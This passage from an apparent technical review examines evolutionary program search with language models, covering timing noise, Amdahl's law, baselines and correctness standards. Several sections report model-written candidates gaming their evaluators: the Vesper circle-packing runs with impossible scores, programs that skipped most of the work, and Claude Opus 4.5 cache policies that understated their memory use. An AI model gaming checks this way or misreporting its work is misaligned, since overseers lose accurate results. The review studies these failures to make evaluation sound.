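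The main run generated and evaluated about 2,500 candidates. It closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best possible performance, though the gain on the test data was smaller than the optimised score had suggested. Kramár and colleagues attributed much of the early progress to luck. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, and the search had selected candidates that happened to get good ones. They reduced the effect by training each candidate from several seeds. This qualifies the advice to fix the seed, because a candidate can repeatedly score well on one fixed seed and still do worse on others.

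Their test data also deliberately differed from the search data, and this revealed a decline that the optimised score did not measure. Overall test error fell from 3.53% for the starting probe to 2.53% for the final one. But the score had left out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. On a set of known jailbreaks, the share of attacks that the probe missed rose from 2.4% to 11.3%. These figures have no error bars, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

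Each time researchers change the evaluator because of a held-out result, that result influences the next search. After several rounds, the held-out data is no longer fully independent, so a final check needs inputs that nobody has looked at yet.

### CodeEvolve's checks for Java and Apex

Most published evaluators score short, self-contained programs. *CodeEvolve* (Borra, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for company software at Salesforce, which is written in Java and in Apex, Salesforce's own programming language. The system builds on OpenEvolve. It uses recordings of running software to find the methods that take the most time, and lets the model edit only those. (Assumpção and colleagues released an unrelated open-source framework, also called CodeEvolve, in 2025.)

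A Java candidate must first build and pass the unit tests. The evaluator then measures its speed, analyses the code without running it, and asks a language model to review it. For Apex candidates, the evaluator checks the syntax, runs tests in a sandbox, checks the code against Salesforce's resource limits, and does an Apex-specific review. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 control how far a candidate gets through the stages. If a candidate fails to compile or fails a test, a repair agent gets the error messages and can fix the candidate before it enters the population.

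The model's review has a weight of only 0.1 in the score. A low weight seems wise, because Google Cloud advises against using a language model's ratings directly as a score. It calls them slow, noisy and easy to exploit.

Borra and colleagues tested parts of the system on Apex code, with 20 candidates per run. In one comparison, they added a hard gate to OpenEvolve so that only programs passing all unit tests stayed in the population. The average number of passing candidates rose from 7.9 to 9.8, though the number varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about four. The average score rose from 0.65 to 0.85, but the best score hardly changed, from 0.9415 to 0.9419, so the gate improved the population without leading to a better final program. The full system, with the repair agent and better prompts, produced 19.5 passing candidates out of 20.

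For Java, the researchers chose seven slow functions from Salesforce's main codebase and timed them on recorded production traffic, replayed in a sandbox. The average speed-up was 15.22 times, mostly because one function ran 90.34 times as fast. Another ran 8.44 times as fast, and the other five ran between 1.21 and 2.06 times as fast. The median speed-up was 1.85 times, and without the largest value the average would be 2.7 times.

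The function with the largest speed-up originally searched a whole list for each item in another collection. The variant puts the smaller collection into a hash set, where a lookup takes about the same time however many items there are. For collections of n and m items, this reduces the work from about n × m steps to n + m. Two collections of 1,000 items take 2,000 steps instead of a million, but two collections of five take 10 instead of 25. The 90-fold speed-up therefore depends on the collection sizes in the recorded traffic.

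The recorded traffic makes the timing more realistic than invented inputs would. But correctness is checked mainly by unit tests, which cover only the cases programmers thought of. Borra and colleagues could also have used the recordings to compare the outputs of the old and new versions, but they describe using them only for timing. They acknowledge that static analysis and model review do not fully replace checking that the two versions are equivalent.

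### Review by a second model

A language model can also review the evaluator before the search begins. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 11 mathematicians an interface to AlphaEvolve, and the mathematicians used it to set up more than 2,300 experiments in three months. A critique agent read each planned experiment and looked for known weaknesses in its scoring. The mathematicians could also run the evaluator on a small scale before starting a full search.

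Bäuerle and colleagues judged the agent effective at catching common flaws, but exploitation remained frequent once searches began. One participant said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". The agent worked from a list of patterns that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen, so it was poorly suited to predicting new ones. The study had no comparison group without the agent, and the researchers describe the evidence for their tools as limited.

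Vesper instead has a model review each candidate. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) added a step after scoring in which a second agent reads the candidate's code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged candidates can't become parents. In two runs on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, the reviewer flagged about 8% of the candidates from GPT-5.2-Codex, and about 17% when that model could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none from the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but results from two models on one problem are weak evidence for such a general claim.

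The experiment also shows that a simple check can be effective. Without the reviewer, the highest score recorded for GPT-5.2-Codex was over 10 billion, while the best genuine packings score about 2.636. Circles that fit into a square of side 1 without overlapping have a total area of at most 1, so the radii of 26 circles cannot add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded all scores above 3 after the search, and the best remaining packing scored 2.63599, the same score as the best one found with the reviewer. For the smaller model, the runs with review ended with lower scores (2.627 compared with 2.636 without the database), perhaps because the reviews used part of the token budget.

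Few programs have such a limit. A reviewer might catch exploits whose scores look plausible, but it can only give an opinion about the code, and it may overlook the same unusual input as the model that wrote the code. Circle packing doesn't test how well a reviewer catches unusual inputs, because the problem has only one input.

The following table compares the checks and the inputs they cover.

| System | Checks on a candidate | Inputs covered during the search | Checks outside the search |
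|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, as Google Cloud recommends | Validation, tests, performance | The user's fixed workload | Winners on held-out data |
| Systems research, as Cheng and colleagues describe it | Validity and performance, usually in a simulator | Predefined workloads, ideally diverse and with edge cases | Real system, as the last stage of a proposed cascade |
| CodeEvolve for Java (Borra and colleagues) | Build, unit tests, speed, static analysis, model review | Cases in the unit tests; inputs of the performance tests | None described |
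| CodeEvolve for Apex (Borra and colleagues) | Syntax, sandbox tests, resource limits, model review | Cases in the sandbox tests | None described |
| AlphaEvolve for Gemini probes (Kramár and colleagues) | Classification error, averaged over several training seeds | Validation prompts | Test prompts that differ from the validation prompts |
| AlphaEvolve for mathematicians (Bäuerle and colleagues) | The user's evaluation function | The user's mathematical problem | Critique agent and trial run before the search |
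| Vesper (Ishibashi and colleagues) | Score, then review by a second agent | One packing problem | Scores above 3 discarded in runs without review |

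## What a reported speed-up shows

Researchers usually report the speed-up of the best-scoring candidate from a whole search. A headline such as "20% faster" can combine three claims: that the variant is faster on the tested workload, that the software is faster in use, and that the improvement came from evolutionary search. A single timing during the search provides weak evidence for the first claim and very little for the other two.

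### Picking the fastest of many timings

A program's running time varies slightly between runs, because other processes, the processor's temperature and the contents of its caches keep changing. Suppose a search produces 1,000 variants, all exactly as fast as the base program, and the timing errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%. The search keeps the variant with the shortest time. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winner appears about 3.24 × 2% = 6.5% faster by chance.

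| Equally fast variants | Expected largest draw | Apparent gain with 2% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.7% |

The false gain grows slowly with the number of variants but in direct proportion to the noise. Averaging four independent timings per variant halves the noise and therefore the false gain. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) points out that it also invalidates the usual confidence intervals, which ignore how the winner was chosen.

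A search can plausibly produce a large batch of variants with no real gain. In *Efficiency Hallucination*, Wilson, Kaiser and Musau (2026) gave nine language models five short programs from the fastest known human solutions and asked them to make the code faster. The models edited the code in all 45 trials. When the prompt told them to suggest an edit only if they were more than 90% confident that it would help, they left the code alone in 20 of 45. This was a small pilot, and the models could not run the code. But a search that has nearly exhausted the possible improvements will probably keep receiving edits, and noise then strongly influences which one wins.

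Usually some variants really are faster, and then only part of the measured gain is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for that part. Leaving out a term that averages zero on fresh data, the expected overstatement is

(1 - h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured speeds, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected largest draw from the table above. If real differences and timing noise each have a standard deviation of 2%, σ is about 2.8% and h² is 0.5. The best of 1,000 candidates then measures about 9.2% faster than the average candidate, and half of that lead is luck.

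Noise can also lead a search to accept a slower program. If a candidate is 2% slower than its parent and the noise is again 2%, the candidate will look faster about 16% of the time. By the paper's calculation, the error in those cases averages 1.53 standard deviations, or about 3%, so the search adds the candidate to its database as about 1% faster than its parent.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) contains a real example, though it concerns the success rate of software built around a language model, not running time. Three versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the search accepted them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when the researchers measured them again. In another run, one lucky score was so high that the search rejected the next eight candidates. The researchers now remeasure each accepted version before comparing the next candidate with it.

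Gideoni and colleagues ran into the same problem when they searched for scaffolds, programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer a question. When they tested the winning scaffolds ten more times on the same questions, accuracy was lower than it had been during the search. Testing promising scaffolds more times during the search helped them choose better ones.

Researchers can remove the selection bias from a reported speed-up by timing the winner and the base program again and reporting only the new times. Errors in the new times didn't influence the choice of winner, so they are as likely to make it look slow as fast. In the example with 1,000 equal variants, the average reported gain would drop from 6.5% to zero. But if researchers time ten finalists again and report the fastest, a smaller bias returns, and they need another round of timings for that finalist.

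Fresh timings can't correct errors that affect every run. *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments* (2016) uses a mathematical model of timing to show that interruptions from outside the program don't always average out, which implies that even a very long series of runs can overestimate the running time. A speed-up is a ratio of two times, so it will be too high if the base program ran while the machine was busy and the variant ran while it was quiet. Alternating between them spreads the interruptions more evenly.

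It is hard to say how much of this noise remains in published comparisons. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to speed up whole applications, provides one estimate. It judged the same final programs from three runs with GPT-6 Astra twice, and the variation between judgings accounted for about a third of the variance between runs. With only three runs, that share is very uncertain. It also includes more than timing noise, because the benchmark draws new inputs for many tasks at each judging.

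### From one function to the whole program

Even an accurate speed-up applies only to the code that the researchers timed. Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 5 of them in `count_distinct`. A search makes the function 15 times faster, so it now takes a third of a second. The rest of the program still takes 95 seconds, so the whole run takes about 95.3 seconds, a speed-up of about 1.05.

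This calculation is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a function takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times faster, the speed-up of the whole program is

1 / ((1 - p) + p/s).

| Function's share of running time | 2 times faster | 15 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 6.25 | 10 |

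If a function takes up 5% of a program's running time, making it 15 times faster gives nearly all of the possible benefit. Further searching would be more useful on the code that takes up the other 95%. Amdahl's law also explains how a 23% speed-up of Google's matrix kernel could shorten training by only about 1%.

Averages over several functions or inputs can mislead even more. Suppose one function goes from 10 milliseconds to 1, while another stays at 1,000. The speed-ups are 10 and 1, which average 5.5, but the total time falls from 1,010 milliseconds to 1,001, or by less than 1%. CodeEvolve's average speed-up of 15.22 at Salesforce is the same kind of average, so we can't work out how much faster the software became without knowing each function's share of the running time.

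The share p has to be measured with the software in normal use, since it may be quite different on the search's workload. A function that takes up most of the running time in a test with long lists may hardly matter to users with short ones. Amdahl's law also assumes that the parts of a program run one after another. If the function runs alongside a slower task, such as a download, making it faster may not shorten the user's wait at all.

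A gain can also disappear when the inputs change. Pelleriti and colleagues examined C++ programs that search systems had evolved for programming contests scored on solution quality. The systems received only the results of public tests, and the researchers later scored 30 runs on the contests' private tests. In nine runs, the final program scored better than the base program on the public tests but worse on the private ones. Six of these losses were under 70 rating points, but the largest was 1,995.

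### Would a simpler method have found it?

A large, real speed-up doesn't show that evolution was necessary. The language model might have written the same program on the first or fiftieth attempt without seeing earlier candidates. To find out, researchers have to run a simpler method with the same model, the same evaluator and the same budget.

The simplest control, used in *Accelerate Bench*, is to try a few standard settings on the unmodified code, such as the compiler's highest optimisation level and one thread per processor core. If these settings achieve most of a variant's speed-up, the rewriting contributed little. The more common control is repeated sampling, in which a model writes many programs independently and the evaluator picks the best.

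In the comparison on nine mathematical problems described earlier, Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve as the evolutionary system. They also tested repeated sampling and a procedure intermediate between the two, which starts with 20 programs, shows the model three of them at random, asks for 20 more, and starts over after ten rounds. On the $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 turns. The two methods that built on earlier programs practically tied, with average ranks of 1.89 for ShinkaEvolve and 1.83 for the intermediate procedure, and repeated sampling came last at 2.28.

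How people set up the problem made a bigger difference. In one of the nine problems, the goal is to lower a mathematical bound as far as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods also reached 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This improvement was almost 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. In circle packing, a helper function in the prompt raised the result of repeated sampling from 2.632 to 2.63598, the same as ShinkaEvolve's.

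The researchers also tested the methods on ten machine learning competitions, with 24 hours for each. The intermediate procedure matched or beat AIDE, a search system built for such competitions, on six of the ten, while independent sampling lost to AIDE on most of them. Nearly every first attempt crashed, so they had to let both simple methods use the error messages to repair their programs.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested how much such comparisons depend on the number of runs in *Evolution or Illusion?*. They ran OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX (which changes its own selection rule as it runs) on the same five tasks with the same small model, GPT-5 mini. Each system ran 40 times on each task, for 200 turns per run, so the researchers could calculate the expected best result for any number of runs and any run length up to those limits.

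The ranking of the systems changed with the budget. On the task of planning data transfers between cloud regions, EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each had 40. More turns did not always help. AdaEvolve got its best result in scheduling database transactions after 40 turns per run, and the remaining 160 turns brought no improvement. Many papers rank systems on one to three runs, so small differences between the systems may well be due to chance. AdaEvolve's developers used three runs in the circle-packing comparison described earlier.

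*Evolution or Illusion?* mainly compares evolutionary systems with each other. A follow-up by the same researchers, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), compares them with 8,000 independent samples per task. It counts tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because a candidate in an evolutionary search uses more of them than an independent sample does. The evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, which get longer during the run. Each evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and each independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, so the same number of tokens is enough for about six times as many independent samples.

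The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling, and gives the range across the three systems. A value of 1.05 means evolution scored 5% higher. The researchers first removed programs that had scored well by skipping most of the work. One of these had made AdaEvolve look five times as good as sampling at scheduling transactions.

| Task | Same number of candidates | Same number of tokens |
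|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Data transfers between clouds | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Placing language models on processors | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution had a clear advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. On the other problems it gained at most 6%, even when both methods produced the same number of candidates.

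### What happens inside the runs

Two studies of search records help explain these small margins. Pelleriti and colleagues examined runs of 100 turns each and found that the best program was a median of six steps from the base program on mathematical problems and four on contest problems. Most of the turns went to branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

To test whether the breakthroughs were repeatable, the researchers also picked 36 points where a run had reached a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost never matched the original, but the median result reached 76% of its score. So the prompt built up by the search was useful, but reaching the record also took luck. In the tuning experiment described earlier, adjusting the numbers in a mid-run program usually matched the run's final score. Together, these results suggest that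 cheaper methods could replace much of the later search on mathematical problems.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 language models in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* by running each in the same search loop on eight tasks, including route planning, finding equations that fit data, and packing items into bins. Each model had two runs per task, with 30 rounds of ten candidates in each run.

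A language model's best answer without any search predicted its final score well, but models that started out nearly equal could finish with very different scores. The models that did well often produced a candidate slightly better than its parents. When the researchers added how often this happened to their statistical model, the share of variance it explained rose from 20% to 37%. The novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final score.

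Part of this relationship is almost true by definition, since a run that keeps improving will usually finish with a higher score. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment in which they replaced some of a good model's candidates with candidates from a model that less often produced candidates better than their parents. The more they replaced, the worse the results became on route planning and bin packing, with a weaker effect on prompt writing. The replacement model may have differed in other ways too, and the 15 models studied were old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study also can't show whether evolution beats sampling, because its baseline without search had only 12 samples, compared with 300 candidates per run.

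These five studies suggest that the choice of search system affects the final score less than developers' comparisons tend to imply. Much of the score depends on the model, the formulation of the problem and small adjustments to a decent program. However, none of the studies scored programs on how fast their own code ran, so applying this conclusion to speed-ups is an extrapolation.

### Where evolutionary search still helps

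Defenders of evolutionary search have several good answers. One is that the comparison by tokens stopped early, when the independent samples ran out. By then, evolution had used about a fifth of its recorded budget and was still improving, while the last doubling of the number of samples had improved sampling's results by less than 4% on every task. Oved and colleagues therefore describe the margins in their table as lower bounds.

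Tokens are also only part of the cost. Six times as many samples need six times as many evaluations, and if each evaluation takes ten minutes on expensive hardware, the evaluations can cost far more than the model. In that case, the column for equal numbers of candidates is the fairer comparison. It favours evolution slightly more, but the difference is still small on four of the five tasks.

Even a small speed-up can be valuable. Google considered saving 0.7% of its computing resources a major result, and a 5% gain on a program that runs on thousands of machines could save enough money to cover an extensive search.

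The control may also be too different from the task of improving existing software. In these studies, independent samples start from a description of the problem. A model can write a new circle-packing program from a description, but it can't be expected to reproduce a large working codebase that way. A better control would ask the model for many independent edits to the same base program and keep the fastest result. Comparing evolution with this control would test whether combining several rounds of edits gains more than the best single edit.

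The case for evolution is clearest on tasks with a long series of possible improvements, where each good program makes the next one easier to find. The Heilbronn problem seems to be like this. In the experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, independent sampling did worst on it, scoring 0.0334 compared with ShinkaEvolve's 0.0356. But their intermediate procedure reached 0.0365 without selecting by score, so the benefit may come from building on any earlier programs, not just high-scoring ones. Tuning can also help a lot on this problem. In one Heilbronn run that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the search finished at 0.521 on that benchmark's own scale, and tuning the numbers in an earlier program raised that program's score to 0.886.

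Evolution can also help when independent samples are too alike. *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026) compares evolution with independent sampling in ten paired runs on programs that search for quantum error-correcting codes. Both methods received the same advice about how to search, and each made seven model calls per run. Evolution, which showed the model its best and latest programs, had an average score of 0.349, compared with 0.146 for independent sampling, at 1.31 times the model cost. Of the 70 independent programs, 69 behaved identically in training, so more samples would probably have added little. But without any advice, evolution did slightly worse than independent sampling, judging by the reported figures.

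*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. With 64 candidates per run, three versions of evolution kept finding better programs, while prompting alone improved little after the first few candidates. Each method got the same number of candidates, so evolution probably used more tokens.

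Direct evidence on running time is scarcer. *ParEVO* (2026) times parallel programs for competitive programming problems and compares repeated sampling, repeated refinement of one program, and evolution. The complete system combines evolution with a model that its developers trained specially for parallel code, so its advantage over ordinary sampling doesn't measure the effect of evolution alone.

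Before starting a long search, anyone can run a small test on their own task. They can ask for a few dozen independent edits to the base program, tune the numbers in the best one, and check whether a short evolutionary run with the same total budget does better. If the independent edits are nearly identical or stop improving while the evolutionary run continues to gain, a longer search is easier to justify.

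## What it means for a variant to be correct

A faster variant is an improvement only if it is also correct, but "correct" has several meanings. Some users need exactly the old program's output, while others would accept any valid output. Four standards cover most of the programs that evolutionary search has worked on. In the formulas below, D is the intended domain, x is an input, and P(x) and P′(x) are the outputs of the base program and the variant.

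### Functional equivalence

Two programs are functionally equivalent if

P′(x) = P(x) for every x in D.

An evaluator that uses the base program as its oracle tests this equation, but only for the inputs in the workload.

The output has to include every effect that users or other programs could notice. Suppose a variant of the counting program sorts the list it receives and then counts how often the value changes. It returns the right number but leaves the caller's list in a different order, which the base program does not do. An evaluator that compares only the returned numbers would not detect this.

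With functional equivalence, nobody has to write down what the program should do, because the base program already defines it. But the definition then includes the base program's bugs. Suppose the base program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and a variant calls a faster library function that follows the real calendar rule, under which a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. For 2100, the base program returns True and the variant correctly returns False, so the variant is wrong by functional equivalence.

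Whether to accept this variant depends on what else uses the program. If other software already corrects for the extra day, fixing the bug would break that software. If D contains only the years 1901 to 2099, the two programs always agree and there is nothing to decide. Otherwise the safest course is to fix the base program before the search starts, so that a person decides whether to change the behaviour and the search only has to make the program faster.

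### Equivalence within a tolerance

The numerical tolerance that evaluators use for decimal fractions becomes a standard of correctness if it has to hold on the whole intended domain. It can be absolute (a) or relative (r):

|P′(x) - P(x)| ≤ a for every x in D, or

|P′(x) - P(x)| ≤ r|P(x)| for every x in D.

Adding numbers in a different order can defeat both versions. Computers usually store floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits. Near 10¹⁶, stored numbers are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. If one program adds the list [10¹⁶, 1, -10¹⁶] from left to right, it gets 0, while a program that adds 10¹⁶ and -10¹⁶ first gets 1.

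| Program | Order of the additions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P | (10¹⁶ + 1) - 10¹⁶ | 0 |
| P′ | (10¹⁶ - 10¹⁶) + 1 | 1 |

The exact sum is 1, so the variant is right and the base program, which returns 0, is wrong. The evaluator still rejects the variant under a relative tolerance r, because the allowed difference is r × 0, which is zero for any r. It also rejects the variant under an absolute tolerance of 0.01, because the two outputs differ by 1.

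A better tolerance for sums depends on the size of the numbers that go in:

|P′(x) - P(x)| ≤ r(|x₁| + |x₂| + ... + |xₙ|).

With r = 10⁻¹⁵, this allows a difference of about 20 for the list above, because adding such large numbers in this format can easily produce errors of that size. If the application needs more accuracy, the evaluator can calculate the sum with more digits and compare both programs' outputs with that result. For this list, the comparison would show that the variant is more accurate.

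Tolerances also add up. If each child only had to stay within 1% of its parent, the output could drift by 22% in 20 generations. The evaluator therefore has to compare every candidate with the base program.

### A specification with several right outputs

Many tasks have more than one right answer. A specification is then a condition S(x, y) that is true whenever y is an acceptable output for x, and the variant is correct if

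S(x, P′(x)) is true for every x in D.

For a program that sorts a list, S requires that y contain exactly the items of x and that y be sorted. Without the first requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

Suppose a help desk sorts its requests by priority. Ana's request has priority 2, Ben's has priority 1 and Cem's has priority 2, and they arrived in that order. The base program returns Ben, Ana, Cem, and a faster variant returns Ben, Cem, Ana. Both lists are in order of priority, so the variant satisfies S, but it is not functionally equivalent to the base program because it puts Cem before Ana.

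However, the base program always left requests of equal priority in their original order, a property called stability. The help desk therefore answered the oldest request first within each priority, perhaps without anyone having planned it. With the variant, Cem gets an answer before Ana, who has been waiting longer. People relied on stability, but the specification S didn't require it. If it did, each list would have only one correct output, and the variant would fail.

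### Heuristics

A heuristic is a rule that gives good answers without guaranteeing the best one. Schedulers are a typical example. The standard has two parts: the output must be valid, and its quality must be no worse than the base program's. If V(x, y) means that y is valid for x, and q(x, y) is its quality, the strict version is

V(x, P′(x)) is true and q(x, P′(x)) ≥ q(x, P(x)) for every x in D.

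The usual version keeps the condition on validity for every input but compares only average quality:

Σ p(x) q(x, P′(x)) ≥ Σ p(x) q(x, P(x)),

where p(x) is how often input x occurs. The two versions can disagree about the same scheduler. In this invented example, the numbers are minutes until all jobs are finished, so lower is better.

| The day's jobs | Base program | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Many short jobs | 10 | 7 |
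| A mixture | 20 | 16 |
| One very long job | 30 | 34 |
| Average, if all three are equally common | 20 | 19 |

The variant is better on average but fails the strict version because of the very long job. The average also depends on how common each kind of day is. If half of all days have a very long job and the other two kinds make up a quarter each, the base program averages 22.5 minutes and the variant 22.75, so the base program is better. Anyone who claims an average improvement therefore has to say which inputs they averaged over.

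A reasonable compromise is to require a better average and limit the loss on any single input, for instance to 10%. The variant would fail this test too, since 34 minutes is 13% more than 30. A variant that produces any invalid output should still be rejected, however good its average is.

### Specialisation, overfitting and error

All four standards refer to D, so a variant can be wrong for one intended domain and right for a smaller one. Genetic improvement researchers, who evolved existing software before language models could write the edits, encountered this problem early. *Evolutionary Improvement of Programs* (White, Arcuri and Clark, 2011) proposed using genetic programming to reduce an existing program's running time, memory use or power consumption. *Multi-objective improvement of software using co-evolution and smart seeding* distinguishes the inputs that matter for correctness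 from those that matter for speed. Its goal is a version that is semantically equivalent to the original but runs faster for a given probability distribution of inputs. Such a program may be slow on rare inputs, but it must still handle them correctly.

In practice, the field judged correctness mainly by tests. *The State and Future of Genetic Improvement* (Langdon, Ding and colleagues, 2019), a summary of a 2019 workshop, reports the argument that no number of tests can define exactly what a program will do in all circumstances. Participants also suggested that an approximate answer may be good enough for some programs. So an evolved program could differ from its original in ways that some users would welcome and others would call bugs.

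A variant is a *specialisation* if its developers name a subset of D, the variant is correct on that whole subset, and people use it only there. *Overfitting* means that a variant does well on the workload because it relies on features of the workload that other inputs in D lack. Nobody has named this limit, and often nobody knows it exists. Outside the workload, an overfitted variant may give wrong answers, or right answers slowly. An *error* is a wrong output for an input that the variant is supposed to handle. Overfitting can cause errors, but a variant can also contain an ordinary mistake that never helped its score.

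Whether the flag variant of `count_distinct` is correct depends on how its developer presents and guards it, as well as on its code. It is a legitimate specialisation if the developer states that it works for lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999 and adds a check that stops any other list from reaching it. If the developer instead offers the same eight lines as a replacement for the base program, whose intended domain is all lists of whole numbers, the variant is wrong. Stating the range in a comment would not be enough, because the variant can return a wrong count for negative numbers without any warning. The check takes time, so the developer has to include it when measuring the speed-up.

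### Bowtie2 and the reads it was tuned for

Genetic improvement's most striking speed-up is in Bowtie2, a 50,000-line program that matches short pieces of DNA against a reference genome. The matching is approximate because the scanners that produce the pieces make mistakes and people's DNA differs. Langdon and Harman's *Optimising Existing Software with Genetic Programming* reports an evolved version that was 70 times faster on average and found slightly better matches. In *Improving Source Code with Genetic Programming* (2014), they describe edits that only delete, move or insert existing lines. The final version contained seven such changes.

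The researchers measured the 70-fold speed-up on reads that the search had not used, so it was not simply a result of memorising the workload. But both sets were the same kind of read, single sequences of 36 DNA letters from one type of scanner at the Broad Institute. In *Performance of genetic programming optimised Bowtie2 on genome comparison and analytic testing*, Langdon (2015) later ran the evolved program on a public benchmark with longer, artificial reads, for which the correct match is known. The table shows his results for single reads with the original release of Bowtie2.

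| Length of reads | Gain in speed | Correct matches, original | Correct matches, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 letters | 14% | 89.23% | 89.05% |
| 150 letters | 25% | 93.58% | 93.20% |
| 250 letters | 23% | 97.14% | 96.04% |
| 400 letters | 8% | 98.77% | 96.50% |

The average gain was 27% across tests that included a newer release and paired reads, which is still useful but a tiny fraction of the gain on the original task. On the longest reads in the table, the share without a correct match nearly tripled, from 1.23% to 3.50%. The 8% speed gain on those reads is about one standard deviation of the measurement, so it may not be real.

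Read length can't be the whole explanation. *Which is faster* (2013) tested the same program on pairs of reads from human blood samples at University College London's Cancer Institute. These reads also had 36 letters, yet the gain was only about 26%. The data came from a different laboratory, and Bowtie2 has to combine the results for the two reads in a pair, a step that the search did not target.

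Langdon treats the evolved program as a specialisation, writing that he would normally recommend a new search for new circumstances. By the standard for heuristics, the program improves on the original for the short single reads and trades accuracy for speed on many others. At least some of the seven changes were more general, however. Bowtie2's developers later made three of them by hand, possibly without knowing that the search had found them.

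People who cite such a result can easily leave out the range. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (Yuan and Banzhaf, 2022) mentions the 70-fold average as an example of the field's success but not the kind of reads it was measured on. A reader might reasonably conclude that Bowtie2 itself had become 70 times faster.

### Regular expressions that fit their test strings

A regular expression is a pattern that describes pieces of text, such as email addresses. *A Search for Improved Performance in Regular Expressions* (Cody-Kenny, Fenton and colleagues, 2017) used genetic programming to speed up nine of them, most from widely used software. Each candidate's score was its running time plus its number of matching errors. The time added at most 1 point and any detected error added at least 1, so a fast pattern with a detected error could not beat a correct one.

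The researchers also made the tests harder. They took a string that the original pattern accepted and cut characters off its ends or replaced them one at a time until the pattern rejected it. The rejected strings became new tests. All nine patterns still became faster, by factors from 1.07 to 112.64. The largest gain was on a pattern chosen because it was known to be extremely slow.

One pattern checks whether a text is a MAC address, the identifier of a network device, written as exactly twelve characters from 0 to 9 and A to F:

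```text
^[0-9A-F]{12}$            original
^[0-9(?!9-G).]{12}$       evolved, 1.57 times as fast
```

The square brackets list the permitted characters. The evolved list includes the full stop, so the pattern accepts a row of twelve full stops as a valid address, an error that none of the tests had caught.

Another pattern reads grammar rules and labels the two parts it extracts from each rule. The original accepts rule names of any length, while the evolved pattern accepts only names with exactly six characters between the angle brackets. The evolved pattern also changes the labels from `rulename` and `production` to `ppa` and `oofudxisn`, which would break any program that looks up `rulename`. The evaluator did not test the extracted parts, so it did not penalize the new labels.

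Cody-Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that their results are "specialisations of the regexes to the input data" and expect the search to remove any function that the tests don't cover. But a range of inputs limited to the test strings is too narrow to be useful. A pattern that checks addresses has to reject text that nobody anticipated, and no user can promise to supply only the strings from the experiment. Putting the evolved address pattern into a web form would be an error by any of the four standards.

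### Vulcan's case for deliberate specialisation

*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) argues that many heuristics in computer systems should be specialised. Its main example is a cache, a small, fast store for data that a program may soon need again. When the cache is full, an eviction policy decides what to remove. The researchers ran 17 existing policies on 106 recordings of storage traffic, each from a different customer. No policy was best on even half of the recordings, and the ranking changed with the size of the cache. A single general policy therefore performs somewhat worse than a specialised one could in almost every case, but people can't design a new policy by hand for every customer.

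A language model could do this work, but the researchers' first attempt showed why it needs limits. They let Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite eviction policies in a cache simulator for 50 rounds, with few restrictions on the code. Several policies, including the highest-scoring one, understated how much memory they used for records about each object, reporting 16 bytes when they used up to 40. The simulator used the reported number to decide whether the cache was full, so it let in too many objects and overstated the share of requests the cache could answer.

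This effect is larger for smaller objects. If each object takes 100 bytes, a cache that counts 116 bytes per object instead of 140 holds about 21% more objects than it should. With objects of 4,096 bytes, the excess is only 0.6%. After the researchers corrected the policies by hand, the best one improved on evicting the oldest object by 1.2% to 13.66%, about as much as several policies designed by people. By the standard for heuristics, the uncorrected policies were invalid because they exceeded the cache size, but the evaluator measured only their quality.

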